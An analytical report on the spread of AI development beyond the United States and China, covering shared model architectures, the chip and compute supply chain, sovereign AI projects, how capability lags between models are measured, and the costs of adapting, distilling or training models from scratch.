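# The spread of AI development across countries, designs and strategies, and its effect on risk

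## What it means for AI development to spread

Pluralisation is the spread of AI development to more independent developers, technical designs and strategic goals, in more places. Development started out concentrated in the United States and China. About 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most capable AI is in those two countries, based on a June 2025 estimate, and their companies have developed almost all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Activity elsewhere has increased quickly. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 by mid-2026, in 67 countries.

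It is hard to conclude anything about risk from such a count without knowing what has spread. A ministry that adapts an American model to its country's language raises the count, but it contributes no new design and perhaps no independent ability to build models.

### Actors, architectures and strategies

AI development can spread in three ways, any of which can happen without the others. The spread of actors means that more independent organisations build AI, whether companies, governments or universities. The spread of architectures means that those organisations use a wider range of technical designs. The spread of strategies means that they have a wider range of goals for the technology. For example, one developer sells access to the strongest model it can build, another gives its models away, and a government may mainly want to keep its own files on its own machines.

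Architecture is the clearest example. Most general-purpose models share a basic design, the transformer, which lets them improve with large amounts of data and computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A transformer processes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses an operation called attention to weigh how much each earlier token bears on the next. While it runs, it stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token, the keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a long document, this takes a lot of memory. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the keys and values before storage and expanding them again on use. This requires one extra matrix multiplication, as *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* explains (Raschka,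 2025). DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, combined this with a second efficiency measure, the mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 parallel sub-networks, of which only a handful work on any given token, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at a time.

Three other developers, two of them outside China, then adopted DeepSeek's design with few changes. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, enlarged it to a trillion parameters for its Kimi K2. The French developer Mistral (2025) barely changed the scale. Raschka found that its Mistral Large 3 has "exactly the same architecture", except that it has half as many experts, each twice as large. In South Korea, a group of companies and universities led by SK Telecom built A.X K1 to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". Its specification in the CNAS index lists both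 of DeepSeek's techniques and the same 61 layers as DeepSeek V3.

The pattern holds beyond these four, though it has limits. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 138 model cards by the kind of attention they use. Latent attention and its close relatives account for 36, including models from Tencent, Zhipu and India's Sarvam. Another 96 use grouped-query attention, an older way of saving the same memory, and just one has no attention. But 23 cards mix attention with recurrent or linear layers that need less computation, so designs are still changing. The tally also counts releases, which gives more weight to developers that release many models, and it has no cards for closed models such as Anthropic's Claude. Models that share a design can still differ in other ways. Raschka infers that Mistral probably trained its model from scratch, because it uses its own method of cutting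 text into tokens. Much of the difference between good and poor models now comes from training.

A single developer can also produce several designs. Alibaba's Qwen team has published models with grouped-query attention, models that include some linear attention layers, and one with its own form of sparse attention.

A count of new actors does not show how independent each one is. Of the 25 national model projects in the CNAS index that disclose what they started from, 14 build on Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. Another 21 projects had trained a model from scratch by June 2026. A project that trained its own model can produce a successor on its own schedule, while one that adapted Llama has to wait for Meta or find another base.

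Strategies vary even within one country. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that passes customers' requests to the model. Meta publishes trained models for download. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, also publishes the training data and code, and the chip designer NVIDIA falls in between. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build the institute's models, lists some motives for openness. A large company may gain when a product that complements its own becomes cheap. Scientists want models they can study, and others object to leaving such a powerful technology under the control of a few.

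An April 2026 paper from Chatham House, a London policy institute, distinguishes three races between states: to develop the most advanced AI, to spread AI through the economy, and to find new uses for it. The paper's forecasts are speculative by its own account, but the distinction is useful. A country that mainly wants its hospitals and factories to use AI hardly competes with a laboratory at the leading edge, so counting it as one more developer overstates the competitive pressure it adds.

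### The AI stack

A developer's independence also depends on the layers beneath its model. The layers that make up an AI service, known as the AI stack, are energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, called much the same layers a "five-layer cake" at Davos in January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) divides the stack more finely, listing minerals, water, networks and data separately and treating talent and regulation as cutting across every layer.

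Energy is the most basic input to AI development. Data centres need cheap, steady electricity, which many places can supply. Tanner and colleagues name Canada, the EU, the Nordic states and the United States, and describe the Middle East as a rising hub. The obstacles are mostly local, such as slow permits, crowded grids and opposition from residents.

The AI chip supply chain depends on a few firms. American companies, above all NVIDIA, design the leading AI processors, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture. Printing the finest circuit patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Two South Korean firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds the processor. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* classes chip manufacture, lithography and high-bandwidth memory as choke points, where trouble at one or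 two firms can hold up the whole chain.

Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out the computing power. American and Chinese firms lead here too, but a government with money can build its own data centre. Infrastructure of this kind makes up 59 per cent of the projects in the CNAS index, and NVIDIA supplies the processors for 45 per cent of those. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found 25 countries where NVIDIA had led or supported the building of "AI factories", ready-made computing centres for AI work.

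The next layer is models. A small number of firms, mostly American and Chinese, can train them at the largest scale. Tanner and colleagues list Britain, France, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates as emerging. Applications, the top layer, are the most widely spread, since a hospital or a bank can build on someone else's model. Each application also depends on whatever the layers below it depend on.

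Models can therefore multiply while the supply of chips stays concentrated. The builders of A.X K1, for example, wanted to rely less on foreign models but trained it on up to 1,536 NVIDIA processors. CNAS judges that a national data centre shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another, and finds it hard to imagine a wholly independent project outside China in the near term. The American industry in turn relies on European lithography, Japanese materials and Korean memory, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out. The concentration of chip supply gives governments a place to apply controls and leaves any country that fears losing access vulnerable.

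### Frontier models, open-weight models and sovereign AI

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. The date matters because newer models supersede older ones. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on certain benchmarks in December 2025, and DeepSeek has since moved on to its V4 series. Most national projects do not aim for the frontier. CNAS estimates that about two-thirds of the models national projects have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

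An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the term from "open source", which also requires such things as training data and code, though experts disagree about exactly which. Open weights can come with conditions. According to Lambert, Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell the model as a service and earn more than $20 million to sign a separate agreement. After release, a developer can monitor how customers use a closed model and can switch it off, but can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

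An AI ecosystem is the connected system of developers, chips, data, capital, users and rules in a region or bloc. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a similarly broad definition that includes talent and security. A country can own a good model but have a thin ecosystem if the capital and customers are elsewhere.

A middle power is a country other than the US and China with enough resources to influence AI development. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers such countries four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

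Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the AI it depends on, whether by securing access to foreign models or by building its own. Definitions differ enough to change how many projects qualify. CNAS includes only projects with government backing, an explicit tie to national interests and substantial public investment. Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to "influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests", which a well-drafted contract with a foreign supplier might partly secure. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, suggests "AI agency" as a better name. There is little dispute that full self-sufficiency is out of reach. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it "a logistical impossibility for most countries", and both CNAS and Chatham House say the same of the superpowers.

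### Who is building

Among American laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models, while Meta and NVIDIA publish model weights. The best-known Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, built their reputations abroad largely with open-weight models.

Europe has one prominent commercial developer, Mistral, and several publicly funded efforts, such as Switzerland's Apertus. The Gulf states, led by the United Arab Emirates, combine their own capital and energy with American chips. The Emirates have released several models, including one for Arabic. In Asia, the governments of South Korea, Japan, India and Singapore support national models, often aimed at local languages.

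Public and academic consortia are a smaller group of developers. A community project trained BLOOM in 2022, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their data and code. These models rarely top leaderboards, but they are valuable because outsiders can study how they were made.

### More risk or less?

Each new developer is one more competitor, and one more organisation that decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Bengio and colleagues call it a "race to the bottom" when competition drives actors to cut back their precautions step by step. Each new developer also gives customers another possible supplier. According to Brookings, a US order in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models led the company to suspend both models for all users. A customer with a second supplier could keep working during the suspension.

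The extent to which a newcomer provides an alternative depends on which kind of spread has taken place. Ten developers that use the same design and the same make of chip still compete and make separate decisions about release, but a flaw in the design or a halt in chip supply could affect all ten. An increase in the number of developers can therefore be enough to bring the drawbacks of pluralisation, while some of the benefits also require variety in design and supply. Much also depends on whether a few frontier laboratories will pull far ahead or open models will stay good enough for most purposes, a question Stanford FSI leaves open. If the leaders pull away, most newcomers will have little involvement with the most dangerous capabilities.

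The spread of AI development can affect risk in several ways. Competition may lead developers to spend less on safety. Where a single release can do great harm, the least careful developer may determine the level of risk for everyone. Systems that share designs or suppliers can fail at the same time for the same reason, and variety can limit these correlated failures. Several AI powers may restrain one another or come into conflict. Common safety rules become harder to agree on and enforce as the number of developers grows. Risk also affects spread, because fear of AI risk and the resulting controls on access give states a reason to build their own systems.

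## How far development has spread and how the gaps are measured

A newcomer's effect on risk depends partly on how close its models are to the frontier. The usual measure is capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a score and a follower matching it. Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models six weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. These estimates cover different models and dates, but much of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the lag.

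### From test scores to months

To measure a lag, an analyst needs a score that stays comparable for years. No single benchmark provides one, because the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into an index. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built its own scale to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. In CAISI's version, model i has a capability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

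p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model has a 50% chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and a better chance of passing an easier one. Fitting the formula to a table of passes and failures gives each model a single capability score.

Epoch AI then converts the scores into a time lag. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and works out how long ago the leading American model was last no better than it, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about December 2025, when the data end, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model that topped the index during this period was American.

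Epoch AI also found that, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and eight index points behind the best closed model. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag in months, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This is a fairly generous rule, and the average lag would be six months if the open model's main estimate had to be strictly higher.

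CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The American model closest to it in capability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the most recent figures, based on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

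Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Over the next 29 days its lag grew to 93 days, because a lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model. Lags measured on release day therefore look shorter than lags averaged over several months, such as Epoch AI's.

The measured gap also depends on which models count as followers. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, less than half the lag it found between Chinese and American models over nearly the same years. The two comparisons share many models, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed. But American open models count as followers only in the open–closed comparison, and some of them were close to the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B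 was 71 days behind at release, by Raschka's count.

Task length gives another way to estimate the lag. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. In this fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open software and calls its calculation simplified, but the result is close to Epoch AI's.

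### Why the estimates disagree

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, was about three times as far behind the American frontier on one index as on another. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On a preliminary Epoch score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Kimi K3 was good at short coding problems and at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and these make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index by weight. It still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

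A lag in general capability is an average over abilities that spread at different speeds. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, Kimi K3 led on website code but was well behind Claude Fable 5 on professional work. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 per cent. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier.

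Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, 24 of them on vision or agentic work. According to scaling01, none tested long documents or cybersecurity, and none was a serious test of mathematics. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the frontier.

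Much of that difference came from tasks that DeepSeek could not have seen. On public benchmarks, CAISI found V4 Pro close to Claude Opus 4.6. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent against Opus's 91 on graduate-level science questions, and 97 against 92 on competition mathematics problems. On two private test sets it fell well behind, scoring 46 per cent against 63 on abstract puzzles and 44 against 60 on rewriting software in another programming language.

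Models may do better on public tests because their training data included the questions, or because developers tuned them towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI considers heavier tuning a plausible reason why open models tend to do worse on private tests, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them to get a particular result. However, it is an agency of one of the competing governments, and outsiders can't check private tests. I would still give its estimate of eight months more weight than the developer's estimate of two, because a private test more directly checks whether an ability carries over to new problems.

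Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a fixed set of benchmarks can't measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on that era's benchmarks. Measured this way, the gap moves in cycles. It widens when a closed laboratory makes an advance and narrows as its rivals work out what it did. The time open models took to catch up with the first closed model halved from each era to the next.

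The trend is striking, but it rests on only three data points, and the benchmarks were chosen partly by "personal taste". The first closed model of an era is also easier to match than the current frontier, which keeps advancing while the followers catch up.

### Unreleased models

All of these lags start from a model's release, which can come well after the developer has the capability. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, though perhaps not in its final version. Anthropic launched it on 7 April as part of a project called Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated Epoch score, followed on 9 June. An analyst who dates this level of capability from Fable 5 understates Anthropic's lead by up to three and a half months.

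Chinese laboratories may also hold models back before release, so the bias favours them only if American laboratories wait longer, and scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the American delay.

A lag also measures only how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, and the follower may need longer than that to reach today's frontier. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind by this measure, but expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. They may have been quicker. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Fable 5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out in November, seven months after Mythos Preview launched. This is only a rough check, because the forecast used the Epoch index.

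### What a gap of 2.7 per cent means

Another much-quoted figure measures the gap in performance rather than time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

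Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning on such a scale. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 39 points this gives 0.56, so voters should prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The 2.7 per cent gap depends on where the rating scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected results would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. The anonymous website *US vs China* also wrongly calls the gap "2.7 percentage points", a unit for the difference between two percentages, such as the shares of test questions that two models answer correctly.

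A 56 per cent win rate is a small lead, and Stanford HAI is right that voters see little difference between the two models. The best models of the four leading American companies were within 22 points of one another, a gap that corresponds to a 53 per cent win rate. But votes measure which answer people like, and many everyday requests are too easy to show which model is more capable. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the leading American model on Arena, which corresponds to a win rate of about 50 per cent, though Raschka's index puts it 130 days behind at release.

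Arena ratings may also reflect developers' familiarity with Arena. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argue that some developers can test several variants of a model privately and that access to more Arena data improves results on similar tests.

### A forecast for 3 December

In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026), who founded the AI company Doubleword, tested how far one could trust a trend circulating online. The gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin fitted a line to the gap and extended it forward, and the fitted line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

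On that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The check isn't exact, because the Progress Index tends to show longer lags than the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out, and about 45 days behind on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it. Even so, the best open model had only matched Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic had since released Fable 5.2.

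Dborin had not believed the forecast either. The same method gave an average gap of just under five months, with almost no trend, when applied to 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. Much of the apparent convergence came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The gap had grown moderately on most of the other measures. Coding could not keep lowering the average at that rate once its lag was nearly gone, so the straight-line forecast was bound to mislead.

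Other extrapolations have the same weakness. Trend lines by scaling01 show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the Epoch index.

### Money, models and computing power

A lag compares only the best model on each side, so it gives little idea of how many organisations could have built that model. Counts and shares of resources are more useful for judging that.

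Private investment in AI is heavily concentrated in the United States. The AI Index puts American private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese total of $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure omits a lot of state money. Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year, according to a summary of the AI Index in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Adding that average to the Chinese total would still leave the United States ahead by about 14 to one, although state spending in recent years may have been well above the average.

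The United States and China are much closer in the number of notable models they produce. The United States produced 50 in 2025 and China 30, according to Caixin Global. This count gives a minor but interesting model the same weight as a frontier one. It is also a poor guide to who can pay for the next generation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

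Computing power, or compute, is distributed across countries more like investment than like models. Epoch AI tracks AI chips through customs records, which works because Taiwanese plants package almost all of the advanced ones. It estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

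Older estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent because they measure different things. The higher figure comes from Epoch AI's survey of large computing clusters in May 2025, which covered only a small part of the world's total. The lower figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is a share of ownership at the end of 2025. It leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

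Smuggling adds substantially to China's stock of AI chips but has little effect on the global distribution. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 NVIDIA H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world's stock was then equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Adding the median estimate would raise Chinese companies' share of the world's stock from just over 5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

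Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, five times the share of all Chinese companies combined.

These owners do not always use the chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Much of the world's AI compute is used for other work, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that frontier developers use less than half of it. A laboratory can therefore reach the frontier without owning many chips if one of a few large companies will rent them to it.

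### The effective number of developers

A simple count of developers treats a giant and a start-up alike. The effective number of developers corrects for size. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Suppose four developers have shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.36, and 1 / 0.36 is about 2.8. The market is therefore about as concentrated as one with 2.8 developers of equal size. A new developer with a share of 1 per cent would barely change this result, though it would raise the number of developers from four to five.

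The same formula works for countries. The table below applies it to only the United States and China, so the highest possible value is two.

| Measure | United States | China | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.9 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 1.3 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 1.1 |

The two countries produce nearly equal numbers of models, but one has most of the compute and private funding, so the effective number of producers by either of those measures is not much more than one. Including the rest of the world would raise the effective number for compute to 1.9 at most, even if every other country's share were tiny.

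AI compute is less concentrated among companies than among countries. Google has about 25 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the other four large American owners together have about 46 per cent. The effective number of owners would be 8.7 if those four were equal in size and everyone else were very small. The real number must be lower, because any inequality among the four, or any sizeable owner outside the group, reduces it.

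The result depends on what the shares measure. Because the formula treats every developer as independent, it measures how widely development is spread among developers but not whether they share designs or suppliers.

### Which layers have spread

Use of AI models from different countries has spread widely. The OpenRouter service passes requests to many developers' models. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and the revenue figures show that most of the money still goes to American companies.

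The ability to build a model near the frontier has spread from the United States to China, with a lag of some months. When developers release a model's weights openly, anyone with the hardware can run it. There is less evidence of a third centre. France's Mistral scored 1,416 points on Arena in March 2026, 87 behind the leader, which means it would lose about 62 per cent of comparisons between the two. According to Poleg's analysis of Epoch AI's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

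Computing power has not spread in the same way, and on recent figures it is becoming more concentrated. China's own chips are unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. TSMC makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind notable models, according to Stanford HAI.

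## How a new developer gets to a capable model

A new developer can adapt an open-weight model, continue its training on local data, distil a stronger model, or train one from scratch. For models of similar size, the cost rises roughly in that order, although distillation can be very cheap if someone else has already trained a suitable base model.

The main expense is computing power. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate for a training run is

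C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

### Adapting an open-weight model

To adapt a model, a developer needs its weights, some GPUs (the processors used for most AI work) and a set of example questions with good answers. The developer trains the model to imitate the answers, a step called fine-tuning. Many developers then have the model write several answers to each question and train it to produce answers more like the better ones.

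These steps cost little compared with building the base model. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a small "sovereign" model, training took about 250,000 GPU-hours, or €500,000 at €2 an hour. Fine-tuning and alignment took about 4,000 of those hours, or €8,000.

Adaptation can help a lot with languages that large developers neglect. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the Swiss public model, with extra fine-tuning for Romansh, a language spoken in the Alps. Bilingual annotators rated translations from German into one variety of Romansh on a scale of 0 to 100, without knowing which model had written them. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 77 and its predecessor 52, while a Mistral model of the same size scored zero. The annotators came from the Apertus team and its professional network, but the gap to Mistral's model is too wide for bias to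 explain. Some of the gain over the predecessor may come from other training.

A developer who adapts an open model still depends on the company that made it and has to follow the model's licence. Llama 4's licence requires derivative models to carry the Llama name, according to Lambert, and Google reserved the right to remotely restrict use of its first three Gemma generations. Courts have not tested most of these terms. Chatham House still considers foreign open models much better for a middle power than foreign proprietary ones.

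### Continuing the training on local data

A developer that wants to change more than a model's style of answering can continue the model's original training, next-token prediction, on new text. This takes billions or trillions of tokens. The developer usually mixes in text similar to the original training data so that the model retains what it learned earlier, and then repeats the fine-tuning.

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a national model this way. It continued the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 200 billion tokens, with an emphasis on Southeast Asian languages. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the formula gives about 10²² FLOP, which would cost less than €100,000 at EngGPT2's cost per operation. The programme later built a version on Alibaba's Qwen instead, so it can change suppliers, but it still needs another developer's base model.

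The Swiss team avoided that dependence by continuing to train its own earlier models. Xu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on another 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, and the 70-billion-parameter one on another 2 trillion. This took about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours for the original large model. These main training runs used less than a quarter of the project's allocation of 9 million GPU-hours. Some of the remaining work went into fixing problems that training had caused. For example, fine-tuning on short texts destroyed much of the models' new ability to find facts in long documents, and the team needed another training stage to restore it.

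### Distilling a stronger model

For distillation, a developer needs access to a stronger model (the teacher), a base model (the student) and a large set of questions. The developer collects the teacher's answers, often including its written reasoning, discards any that fail a check, and trains the student to reproduce the rest token by token.

DeepSeek did this with its own R1 reasoning model as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount of text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. One pass over that much text would take a student with 32 billion parameters less than 10²¹ FLOP, under a fiftieth of what EngGPT2 required. The scores show how much the students kept:

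| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | General maths (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student kept most of the teacher's score on the easier mathematics, but the smallest lost more than half of it on the hardest.

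On single benchmarks like these, distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, or even hundreds. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold but less than tenfold. The evidence is thin. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, a gap that distillation would narrow but not close if Epoch AI's guess is right.

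American accusations suggest that some followers rely heavily on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using outputs from Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds indirect support for the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers in the model's weak results on hacking tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of writing software exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent with their safeguards switched off. Anthropic's filters block such requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of exploits. But Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot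 had put less work into hacking skills. The timing also limits what Moonshot could have gained from Fable 5, because only 37 days passed between that model's release and the announcement of Kimi K3. That is enough time for a late stage of training but hardly for most of it.

The Decoder's report includes no reply from Moonshot. DeepSeek was earlier suspected of training on output from OpenAI's models. During the peer review of its R1 paper in 2025, it denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by those models, but acknowledged that web pages used to train the base model contained some AI-generated text. Outsiders can't settle such disputes, because these laboratories don't publish their training data.

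The teacher model's owner has some control over this route, because it can block suspicious accounts or reserve its best model for selected customers. Copied answers alone are also unlikely to produce broad reasoning ability, so a follower has to build its own systems for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

### Training from scratch

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Switzerland's first Apertus models from scratch on Alps, a public supercomputer for open science. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴ in *Apertus* (2025). The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about €12 million at €2 per GPU-hour. A repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

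The team first had to gather text and remove the pages of website owners who had opted out. It then converted the text into tokens, trained the model and fine-tuned it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. Checking for opt-outs generated so much traffic that internet providers mistook it for an attack. Disks delivered data too unevenly, so the engineers moved the dataset to faster storage. A fault in the GPU driver slowed some runs, and an error in the operating system crashed machines.

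The Swiss institutions now have their own weights, training recipe and experience. They still depend on NVIDIA for the GPUs and much of the training software, and on the American company HPE for the network. Engineers from both companies helped write Coles and colleagues' paper.

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Cosine, a British start-up, is more ambitious and wants to train a frontier model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*. In June 2026 Cosine had memoranda of understanding with companies such as BT and HSBC, but no model yet.

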